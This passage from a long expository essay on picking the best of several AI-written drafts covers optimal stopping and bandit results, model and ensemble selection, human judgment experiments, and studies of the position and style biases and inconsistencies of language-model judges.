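| 1 | 0.330 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.359 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.366 | 0.354 |
| Unlimited | 0.368 | 0.368 |

With two groups, one paid comparison recovers most of what the employer loses when he can't compare candidates freely, and three recover nearly all of it. Changing the cut-off helps a little when the budget is small. With no budget, he should pass over the first half of the candidates, which raises his chance of success to 0.25. With one paid comparison, he should pass over the first 42%, which gives him a 0.334 chance.

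Benomar and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for K groups. With a cut-off of 1/e, the limiting chance of success is at least

(1/e) × [1 − (K − 1)ᴮ⁺¹/(B + 1)!].

The factorial eventually outgrows the power, so the shortfall approaches zero very quickly as the budget increases. The bound is loose for small budgets. With two groups and a budget of two comparisons, it guarantees 0.307, while the true value is 0.359. With ten groups, it guarantees nothing until the budget reaches 21.

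The result for this algorithm doesn't depend on the group sizes, which shows that the algorithm wastes information. If 95% of the candidates belong to one group, the employer can ignore the rest, apply the ordinary rule to that group, and succeed with probability 0.95/e, or 0.349, without any paid comparisons. A separate cut-off for each group is better still. If 70% of candidates belong to the larger group and the budget is zero, he should start accepting members of that group after 40% of the sequence and members of the smaller group after 70%. This succeeds 27.7% of the time, compared with 25% for the best single cut-off.

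The problem is much easier for a reviewer who keeps her drafts. She finds the best email and the best letter without the director's help, then asks the director to choose between the two. With K groups, the director makes only K − 1 comparisons, however many drafts there are.

### Guarantees for any mixture of known sources

The strength model is convenient but narrow. Other results cover independent candidates with any known distributions, but they assume that the overseer sees each candidate's actual value. *Prophets, Secretaries, and Maximizing the Probability of Choosing the Best* (Esfandiari, HajiAghayi and colleagues, 2019) shows that in this setting one fixed threshold gives her at least a 1/e chance of getting the best candidate, whatever order the candidates arrive in. She sets the threshold so that the probability of no candidate exceeding it is 1/e, and takes the first candidate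 that exceeds it. If exactly one candidate exceeds the threshold, which has probability at least 1/e, she is certain to get the best.

No rule can guarantee more than this for long sequences. For n candidates, Allaart and Islas give the exact limit as (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1), which is 0.387 for ten. In the worst case, each candidate after the first has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones and is otherwise worse than all of them. Seeing the values then doesn't help, because they add no information beyond the comparisons. When all candidates come from a single known distribution, seeing the values raises the chance of picking the best to 58%.

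Random arrival restores much of this advantage. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that using one threshold then succeeds at least 51.7% of the time, and that using several comes close to 58% in long sequences if no single candidate is very likely to be the best. An overseer who can only compare drafts has less reason to shuffle them. If she shuffles the ten drafts from the two models and ignores which model wrote each one, she faces the ordinary secretary problem and succeeds with probability 0.399. She did slightly better with either sorted order because she knew where the strong drafts were.

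Similar guarantees exist for less demanding aims. Hill and Kennedy (1992), in *Sharp Inequalities for Optimal Stopping with Rewards Based on Ranks*, derived a general bound for independent candidates when the reward depends only on the chosen candidate's rank. This bound is the best possible when the aim is to choose one of the k best candidates or to get the lowest expected rank. Esfandiari and colleagues show that if the overseer sees the candidates' values, the chance of failing to choose one of the k best shrinks exponentially as k grows.

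### A source that usually loses can have the better best draft

Two sources may differ in how much their drafts vary as well as in average quality, and the strength model can't describe every such difference. Suppose the quality of source A's drafts is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the quality of source B's drafts is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. The difference in quality between a draft from A and one from B has mean 1 and standard deviation √5, so A wins with probability 67%.

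If the quality of a source's drafts is normally distributed, the best of n drafts is on average m standard deviations above the source's mean, where m depends only on n. The expected quality of the best draft is m for A and 2m − 1 for B, so B is ahead once m exceeds 1, which first happens at four drafts.

| Drafts from each source | Expected best from A | Expected best from B | Chance that B's best beats A's best |
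|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 40% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.85 | 61% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.53 | 73% |

A reviewer who tests the two models with single drafts will choose A, which is the right choice if she only ever asks for one draft but the wrong one if she plans to use best-of-8. The strength model would not correct her mistake. Under that model, a 67% win rate means that A is twice as strong, and A's best draft should win 67% of the time for every n. With 16 drafts from each, A's best draft actually wins 27% of the time.

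Weitzman's reservation prices, which apply when the overseer sees values, lead to the same conclusion. If each draft costs 0.1, the reservation price is 0.90 for A and 1.51 for B. She should therefore draw only from B until a draft exceeds 1.51, even though most of B's drafts are worse than a typical draft from A.

The reviewer can detect this difference by comparing drafts from both sources with a reference output as good as the draft she hopes to end up with, instead of comparing A's drafts with B's. If the reference has quality 0, a draft from A beats it 50% of the time and a draft from B only 31%. If the reference has quality 2, a draft from A beats it 2.3% of the time and a draft from B 6.7%. With eight drafts, A has a 17% chance of beating that reference at least once, and B has a 43% chance. For a given prompt and reference, the source that wins more often with one draft is also more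 likely to win at least once when both sources produce n drafts, because that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single draft wins.

This doesn't carry over to win rates averaged over many prompts. Suppose one model beats the reference half the time on every prompt, and another always beats it on half the prompts and never on the rest. Both have a win rate of 50%. With four drafts per prompt, the first model has at least one draft that beats the reference on 94% of prompts, and the second on 50%. Someone who can pick the best draft benefits only from variation between drafts for the same prompt. A reviewer needs several drafts per prompt to tell this variation from variation between prompts.

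### Bandits that seek the highest maximum

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, someone divides a limited number of trials among several sources of unknown quality. The usual aim is the highest total reward, so a good algorithm gradually concentrates on the source with the best average, which is source A in the example above. In an *extreme bandit* problem, also called a max k-armed bandit, only the highest result counts, and with more than a few trials the right source is B. An overseer who will use only one draft has an extreme bandit problem.

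Learning which source has the better maximum is harder than learning which usually wins a single duel, because the relevant drafts are rare. The reviewer needs about 20 duels to conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that A wins most single duels. She needs roughly 120 drafts from each source to conclude, with the same risk, that B beats a reference of quality 2 more often than A does. That many drafts would be absurd for one letter but might be worthwhile for a charity that answers hundreds of similar letters. Even then, the test drafts should include ones she can send.

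### Choosing which models to use

Someone choosing among dozens of models rarely has time to compare all their outputs. *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM Selector, which reduces the work by choosing which prompts to judge. One model serves as the baseline, and for each chosen prompt a judge compares every other model's answer with the baseline's. The method starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best, then updates these probabilities after each set of verdicts. To choose the next prompt, it predicts the verdicts with crude automatic judges and picks the prompt expected to leave the least uncertainty about which model is best. These automatic judges favor the answer whose word sequences are more typical of all the models' answers. At the end, the method returns the model with the highest win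 rate against the baseline.

The researchers tested it on six benchmarks with 151 models in total. On three of them, it needed 58%, 50% and 40% fewer judged prompts than the best competing method to find the best model every time. On the other three, it needed about as many. These savings are in prompts rather than comparisons. On one benchmark, which has 68 models, judging a single prompt takes nearly 70 comparisons. GPT-4 was both the judge for the text benchmarks and one of the candidate models, which is a concern because model judges can favour their own outputs.

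LLM Selector favors the model with the best average, since each model gives one answer per prompt and every win counts equally. In the example with sources A and B, it would choose A against a baseline of quality 0 and B against a baseline of quality 2. Durmazkeser and colleagues prefer a strong baseline because they expect it to give a more informative ranking. A strong baseline also suits someone who plans to use best-of-N, although even a strong model's ordinary answer may be well below the best of sixteen.

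Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*, choose a small committee of models and value it on each task by its best member's output. The best committee may leave out some of the best models. Suppose the strongest model solves six tasks out of ten, the second strongest solves five of the same six, and a third solves three of the four that the first fails. The two strongest models together solve six tasks, while the first and third together solve nine.

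For tasks with right and wrong answers, Neoh and colleagues build the committee one model at a time. The gain from adding a model is the share of tasks that the committee fails, multiplied by the share of those failures that the new model solves, so new models only need to be tested on the committee's failures. The resulting committee solves at least 63% as many tasks as the best possible committee of the same size, minus a small tolerance.

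Pairwise preferences can again form cycles, and with 30 models these can make every committee of three lose to some other committee of three on at least 90% of tasks. The researchers therefore score a committee by its lowest win rate against any single model outside it. Their procedure for building a committee picks a task and a rival model at random. If the rival beats every current member on that task, the procedure compares a possible new member with the rival. This finds a committee that does well against a chosen mixture of rivals. A guarantee against every individual rival requires further checks on a limited list of committees, a random choice among several committees, or a larger committee.

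Neoh and colleagues tested the approach on questions in several languages and on a general benchmark whose scores they converted into comparisons. Committees chosen to complement one another could do much better than committees of the individually strongest models. In the language test, the committees of strongest models even improved after a few of the best models were removed from the pool, apparently because those models solved largely the same tasks. The experiments were small, and the measure assumes that somebody can recognise the committee's best output. Neoh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail. A scientist who asks several models for hypotheses may be misled by a plausible wrong one even though another model was right.

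Both studies take one output per task from each candidate system, whereas the reviewer may ask the same model for eight. She can still use either method if she treats the whole procedure as the candidate. The candidates are then "the best of eight drafts from A" and "the best of eight drafts from B", and each test requires 14 comparisons to find the two champions and one more to choose between them. This takes far more work than comparing single drafts, but it tests the procedure she will use, and in the example above it would favour B.

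## Experiments with people as judges

The calculations for noisy comparisons often assumed a judge who is right 75% of the time, a figure picked for convenience. Experiments with people give some idea of how consistent real reviewers are, whether they would do better with scores, and how well they decide when to stop. Most experiments on judging measure agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody knows for certain which of two letters is better.

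### How often people repeat a verdict

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people make the same choice when they judge a pair of AI answers twice. The researchers analysed judgments from 87 people, each of whom compared pairs of answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on notes about the person's life and preferences, and the other did not. Participants saw both answers side by side and could call either one "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about equally good. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

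If each verdict independently matches a person's settled preference with probability 0.8, two verdicts agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 0.68. So the 75% judge was close, at least for this kind of material. The estimate counts a switch to "about the same" as a reversal. The researchers had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially from each other. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often these people chose the answer that would have served them better, because a person can be consistent and wrong.

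Verdicts of "much better" held up 74% of the time, and verdicts of "slightly better" only 59%. With 46 pairs in the first group and 29 in the second, chance could explain the difference, but it would also be expected if close calls are less reliable. Because of it, the researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" verdicts. A reviewer could use the same distinction by accepting a "much better" verdict at once and asking a colleague about a "slightly better" one.

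Different people also disagree, partly about whether either output is better. *MindTailor* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that two people gave the same verdict about 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer, and 81% of the time when both named a winner. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of AI replies in dementia-care conversations. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.78 for an easier comparison between the researchers' own system and a standard model.

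### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two methods on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small and now very old model. The researchers hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirteen rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis used three of the four. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher rating also won the comparison.

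The two methods gave different results for 59% of pairs, which sounds alarming. Most of these cases involve a tie:

| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods name the same winner | 27.3% |
| Both methods call it a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tie, comparison names a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings name a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% |
| The methods name opposite winners | 14.2% |

Opposite winners are the serious case. They make up about a third of the pairs for which both methods named a winner at all.

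The design can't show how much of this disagreement comes from the method, because different people did the ratings and the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. The same scoring puts agreement between the ratings and comparisons in the table at 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45%). Ratings therefore matched comparisons about as well as different people's comparisons matched each other. Two groups of three should agree somewhat better than one person and a group of three, so the method probably adds some disagreement, but far less than 59% suggests.

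The researchers think that people attend to different things when they compare answers than when they rate them. In one example, workers who compared two answers preferred the dense one because the other seemed dull, while workers who rated the answers marked the dense one down because it was hard to read and strayed from the instructions. The researchers also collected ratings of two answers shown together, and these disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that people's judgments depend on whether they see an answer alone or beside another, not just on whether they are asked to rate or choose.

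Whether people rate or compare answers can also change which system looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model's picks had a win rate 11.2 points higher than randomly chosen answers, and the ratings-trained model's picks had one 5.3 points higher. When people rated them, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, a difference too small to show which model was better with 553 prompts.

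A cleaner experiment has the same people use both methods. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one with Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, judged 50 works per kind on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs within each kind. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how closely the five rankings agreed, with 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

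Some of that advantage may come from the scale. An expert who sorts 50 paintings into five grades has to leave many of them tied, while hundreds of comparisons can separate paintings of similar quality. Comparisons also took far more work, 45,900 judgments against 3,750 ratings, although Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments. Comparisons gave a better order, but the researchers still needed the ratings that experts agreed on to place that order on the scale from 1 to 5. They also cite work by Song and colleagues on machine translation, where side-by-side judgments produced more agreement than marking errors in one translation at a time.

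It is less clear whether comparing is quicker than rating. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers judged 24 pairs of charts. They rated each chart for readability, precision and aesthetics, then saw both together and chose one or called them equal. All these steps together took an average of 148 seconds per pair. At that pace, a reviewer would need about 17 minutes to choose among eight candidates by comparing the current best with each new one, and 69 minutes to compare every pair. The contractors who compared short video clips for Christiano and colleagues needed only a few seconds per pair, so the time probably depends more on the material than on the method.

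### What changes when people see two options together

Long before anyone compared AI outputs, psychologists studied how seeing options together affects people's judgments of them. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to write in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, while others saw only one, and all of them said what salary they would pay.

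Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee attributes the reversal to how easy each quality is to judge alone. The students knew what a good grade was, but had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw it beside 10.

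If this is right, telling people what counts as a lot should remove the reversal. Hsee tested that with 202 students and two CD players, one with clearer sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was given as distortion (0.003% for the clearer player and 0.01% for the other), which means little to most people. Students who saw only one player offered $212 on average for the clearer one and $256 for the one that held more discs, while students who saw both offered $228 and $204. Other students were also told the range of distortion on the market. They offered more for the clearer player whether they saw one player ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186).

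The effect can even make people prefer something that is worse in every respect that matters. In another experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only a dinner set of 24 intact pieces valued it more highly than other people valued a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw the two sets side by side preferred the larger one.

A reviewer who reads one draft at a time is likely to notice typing errors and an awkward opening, because these are easy to judge alone. She is less likely to notice that the letter explains only three of the grant's five uses, because three may seem enough until she sees a draft with five. Comparing the champion with each challenger corrects this, but only for qualities on which the two drafts differ. If no draft mentions the fourth and fifth uses, the reviewer won't learn from the comparisons that they are missing.

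The reviewer also needs both drafts in front of her. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, and point out that someone who sees options at different times may remember an earlier one and compare. If the reviewer reads the challenger and only remembers the champion, she is somewhere between the two ends, and will probably give too much weight to qualities that are easy to judge.

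Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether either way of judging, side by side or one at a time, is reliable. The donor will read only one letter. A reviewer comparing two drafts may choose one for a slightly richer vocabulary that the donor would never notice, and accept a stiff opening that the donor would notice at once. The missing uses of the grant matter even if the donor doesn't notice them, because he is worse off without them. So comparison is the better guide to completeness and accuracy, but for tone it may be wise to reread the winner by itself, preferably the next morning.

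Hsee's work also supports using a reference output. In one experiment, 294 students rated an applicant from abroad who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the range of scores gave an average rating of 5.1 out of 10 to an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.8 to one with 1,400. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst score and 1,400 the best gave average ratings of 3.0 and 8.3. A reviewer who has seen a poor reply and an excellent one to a similar question should be able to judge a single draft much better than a reviewer who has seen neither.

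### Earlier and later drafts

In a chain, every comparison sets an older draft against a newer one. If people generally favour what they saw first or last, this affects every verdict, and experiments have found both tendencies. In a wine tasting that Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues described in 2009, people tried two to five samples of the same wine in turn and then named their favourite. The first sample had a large advantage. In the longer series, tasters who knew a lot about wine also favoured the last sample. In 2005, Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that later performers in the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating received better marks, whether judges gave marks after each performance or at the end.

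Both cases differ considerably from choosing between two letters on a screen, where the reviewer can reread the first as often as she likes. Attachment to the champion seems the more plausible danger for her, since she has already read it several times and may have begun to think of it as her letter.

Such an attachment would partly offset the advantage a chain gives later drafts. If all eight drafts are equally good and the reviewer keeps her champion in 60% of comparisons, the last draft wins 40% of the time and the first only 2.8%. For the first draft to have as good a chance as the last, she would have to keep her champion about 80% of the time. But the attachment could also make her reject drafts that are slightly better than the champion. She can reduce its effect by giving the close comparisons to a colleague who doesn't know which draft is the champion.

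The other drafts a reviewer sees can also change how good a draft seems, even when its rank stays the same. Hsee and colleagues cite work by Hsee and Leclerc, who found that low-quality products seemed more desirable side by side than alone, while high-quality products seemed less desirable. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed how preferences reversed between judging options together and judging them separately. A reviewer who lays out all eight drafts at once may therefore choose a different one than she would have through seven separate comparisons, even if she makes no careless mistakes.

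### How developers collect comparisons

AI developers have mostly collected comparisons to train reward models, and have tried to get more than one verdict from each reading. OpenAI described its procedure in the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Because the pairs from one ranking are closely related, treating them as separate pieces of evidence made the reward model fit its training data too closely. OpenAI therefore trained on all the pairs from a prompt together, and Bansal and colleagues later did the same.

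Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes a procedure closer to the reviewer's. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose one, then marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. To make the responses more varied, Meta drew them from two versions of the model with different randomness settings. It trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the annotator's preference was stronger. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and kept drawing new responses from the latest versions, because a reward model trained on an old version's outputs may judge a new version's badly.

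A grade records some information about how much better one output is, which a simple comparison loses, though one annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "better". If the outputs come from different model versions and one version is much stronger, many comparisons will be easy wins. These give little information about how to choose between two good outputs, which an overseer has to do late in a search.

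### Long outputs

Most of these judgments concerned things a person can take in quickly. The answers that Bansal and colleagues used averaged about 50 words. An expert choosing between two 30-page reports can't take them in that way and will read one and then the other. Even with both files open, she relies on memory for most of what she compares, which moves her towards separate evaluation, where easily judged qualities dominate. She could compare section by section, but a report can be better in most sections and still reach the wrong conclusion.

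Agreement between judges is also a poorer guide to accuracy when outputs are long. Two people who judge a 50-word answer have read the same text, but two experts who judge a report may have checked different tables. They can disagree because only one found the error, or agree because neither did. To measure accuracy, an experimenter would have to plant known errors in long documents and count how often reviewers choose the version without them. Experiments with crowd workers on short answers can't replace this, because experts know more, work more slowly, cost more to ask twice, and are likely to have firm views about how such a report should look.

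### When people stop searching

Experiments on stopping have mostly used the secretary problem, in which a rejected candidate can't be chosen later. Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, showed people only how each candidate ranked among those so far, which is all that comparisons can provide. People tended to stop too soon, and practice didn't seem to help. *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* paid people more for better candidates, instead of paying only for the best one. In both of its experiments, people again stopped too early. The rule that best described their choices had the same form as the optimal one, in which the standards for accepting a candidate depend on how far the search has gone.

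Stopping slightly early does little harm. With ten drafts, passing over the first two instead of the first three lowers the chance of getting the best one by only about three percentage points.

People do learn when they can see values. In *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019), 6,537 unpaid players played an online game 48,336 times. Each game had 7 or 15 boxes containing different sums of money. A player opened them one by one and won only by stopping at the largest sum in any box, opened or not. The sums came from the same distribution in every game, which players did not know at the start.

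The best rule based on ranks alone wins 41% of games with 7 boxes and 39% with 15. Players won less often than that in their first game but matched it by about the second. Over the first ten games, their success rate rose by about 25 percentage points and came within five to ten points of the maximum for someone who knows the distribution (62% with 7 boxes and 60% with 15).

Beginners stopped too early about a quarter of the time when a box was the best so far but not good enough to accept, and they kept going at least a quarter of the time when a box was well above the level at which they should have stopped. In their first game, players most often stopped before reaching the largest sum. They still opened slightly fewer boxes with practice, because they corrected the error of stopping too late fastest. Winning misled some players, as those who had searched too long and won anyway were more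 likely to search too long in the next game, but this effect had gone by the fifth game.

Goldstein and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier experiments found no learning, including small numbers of players and designs that hid the distribution or described it in advance. In their own game, players saw the sum of money in every box after each round, including the boxes they hadn't opened. A reviewer who sends her fourth draft never learns what the fifth would have been. She also sees no sums of money, so she may know little more about when to stop after a hundred letters than after the first.

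The reviewer's situation also differs from these games because she can go back to an earlier draft. In experiments that let people return to earlier options, they searched too little when looking was free and too much when it had a cost. They also seemed to respond to patterns in the sequence that they should have ignored. A reviewer might likewise stop because her champion has won four times in a row, but if comparisons are exact and the source of drafts doesn't change, a winning streak is irrelevant to whether she should continue.

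She can avoid this by deciding on the number of drafts before she reads any. The number doesn't have to be exactly right. In the earlier example where nine drafts were best, stopping at five would lower the net value by only 0.027, and going on to eighteen would lower it by 0.043.

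## Experiments with language models as judges

The charity could have a language model compare its drafts. A model can read eight drafts in seconds and judge the same pair repeatedly, so the main question is how good its verdicts are. The overseer can also choose between comparing drafts and scoring them individually, because a model will readily give a draft 6 out of 7.

### Scores or comparisons

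Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style alone can change a judge's verdict. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions, and recorded which answer a judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, learned or flattering without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the pair again, but it overtook the original winner only about 9% of the time when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The gap was similar for all four judges, two small and two large models from the Llama and Qwen families.

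A second experiment used 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", so that a program could check which answer was better. The judges had to consider only these rules. When two answers obeyed every rule and differed only in style, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. In pairwise comparisons, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties. The researchers then paired a correct answer with one that broke some of the rules but sounded more assertive. This made comparisons much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly affected scores.

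This is the best evidence for scoring, but it exaggerates the advantage. A neutral rewrite would probably have changed some verdicts too, and on an open-ended question some readers may rightly prefer a more confident answer. Stable scores can also be inaccurate, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change a score. If the reviewer has eight drafts scored from 1 to 7, several may tie for first, and she still has to choose among them.

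In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) had three Llama models grade 1,120 answers to university exam questions and 2,100 translations that experts had already graded. The models graded each answer either alone or beside another. In the paired version, the better answer advanced to the next round, and each answer received the average of its grades. The correlation with the experts' grades was 0.405 when the models graded answers alone and 0.441 when they graded them in pairs. It rose to 0.475 when the models saw each pair in both orders. Some of the gain may come from averaging several grades.

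The advantage also depended on the task and the judge. For a 3-billion-parameter judge marking exam questions, grading in pairs with both orders raised the correlation from 0.365 to 0.558. For a 70-billion-parameter judge marking translations, the same method lowered the correlation from 0.397 to 0.268. Sandan and colleagues think a strong model can assess a translation by itself, so a second one only interferes. On exam questions, the second answer may supply knowledge that the judge lacks. The gain was large on easy questions, where the judges had done surprisingly badly when grading answers one at a time, perhaps because they lacked knowledge specific to the course.

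Guan and Du tested newer models and used the same criteria, such as logical soundness, for both methods. In one, the judge approved or rejected each solution, and in the other it compared two solutions. Comparing led to better selections in all 15 combinations of task and generating model. However, a yes-or-no approval is cruder than a score, so this doesn't show that comparing beats scoring. The criteria mattered more than the format. When the judge was asked without criteria which solution was better, even five times per pair, the selections were worse than with approvals in nine of ten cases.

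Scoring therefore seems safer when the judge has a clear standard, such as a list of rules or a marking scheme. This also fits the earlier result on mathematical proofs, where a well-informed grader did better by scoring. Comparing helps when the judge has no such standard and can see from the other draft what is missing. The charity's reviewer can use both, first scoring each draft against a list of facts the letter must contain, then comparing the drafts that pass.

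### When the two drafts swap places

A judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far their rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. Stronger models were generally closer to 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

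These averages can hide the effect of order, because a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others may show no overall lean. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the pairs of summaries on which order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs, and it chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, and it chose the second summary on 68 and the first on 38.

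The direction of the bias can change with the material. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. Guan and Du had GPT-5-mini compare pairs of solutions to competition mathematics problems, and it chose the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the solutions but 68% of the time when Qwen3-8B had. The reviewer therefore can't measure a judge's bias once and apply the same correction to every later comparison.

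The bias is especially harmful in a chain if the champion is always shown first. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good drafts 35% of the time. With eight such drafts, the last to enter the chain wins 65% of the time, and the first wins about once in 1,550 times.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. A chain of eight drafts then takes 14 calls instead of 7. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if it holds in both orders. In a chain, the champion therefore stays unless the challenger wins in both orders, which resembles the lopsided rule for noisy comparisons. Guan and Du instead choose at random when the two orders disagree.

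Either policy is reasonable, because a verdict that changes with the order of the answers is very weak evidence of which answer is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with reference verdicts. When swapping the answers changed the verdict, the judge's original choice matched the reference 47% to 51% of the time, about what chance would give. When the verdict stayed the same, it matched 60% to 69% of the time.

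Asking in both orders has a modest effect on accuracy. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), doing so raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.5% to 68.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and a Llama model gained between 0.7 and 3 points, which could be due to chance. On pairs designed to mislead the judge, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points, because treating a disagreement as a tie discarded some correct verdicts. That loss matters less if the reviewer sends ties to a colleague.

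It may be possible to skip the second call. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, a simple linear classifier used the judge's activations just before its first verdict to predict whether swapping the answers would change that verdict. Its predictions were better than those made without activations. But the classifier needs access to the model's internals, which a charity that pays for a commercial service usually won't have.

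### Cycles among three outputs

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now several generations old. For each of 805 prompts, a judge compared three models' answers in pairs, twice in each order. The researchers averaged the judge's probabilities for each pair and called the result a tie if it fell between 47.5% and 52.5%. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed greatly in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23%, regardless of how similar the models were.

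Most of these cases aren't true cycles. The count includes cases where A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, which even a perfectly orderly judge can produce. If A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 54% of the time. Under the researchers' thresholds, these count as two ties and a win. When they removed the tie range, GPT-4-Turbo's rate fell to between 0.25% and 2.9%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

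GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles also fell, to 2% or less, even though the order of the drafts affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. Xu and colleagues suggest that once the effects of the two orders cancel out, its remaining preferences follow other fixed biases, such as a preference for length. A judge that always chose the longer draft would never produce a cycle, so the absence of cycles doesn't show that a judge is good.

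The researchers also tried different instructions for GPT-4-Turbo on the three similar models. The table gives the number of prompts out of 805.

| Instructions to the judge | Order changes none of the three verdicts | Inconsistent, near-ties count as ties | Inconsistent, no tie range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Choose directly, with a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reason first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
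| Reason first, with a checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reason first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reason first, with a checklist and ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Asking the judge to reason first made it less sensitive to order but roughly doubled the number of inconsistent cases. Allowing ties made both problems worse. A checklist helped slightly when the judge chose directly and not at all when it reasoned first, perhaps because GPT-4-Turbo had written the checklists itself and they were too general to separate similar answers.

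In the first row, 67 of the 68 inconsistent cases came from prompts on which order changed at least one verdict, and only one came from the 217 prompts on which order made no difference. Asking in both orders, instead of once in a random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent cases by 17% to 44%. So if a model judge's verdicts form a cycle, the reviewer should check whether order changed them and look for near-ties before she concludes that no draft is best.

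Newer judges still produce some cycles. Guan and Du tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on one criterion at a time and found consistent verdicts for 89% to 98% of triples. Asking a narrower question may reduce inconsistency. With older Llama judges, Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistencies in 7.6% to 10.8% of cases overall, but in 6.0% to 8.5% when the judge considered only how well the answers followed instructions.

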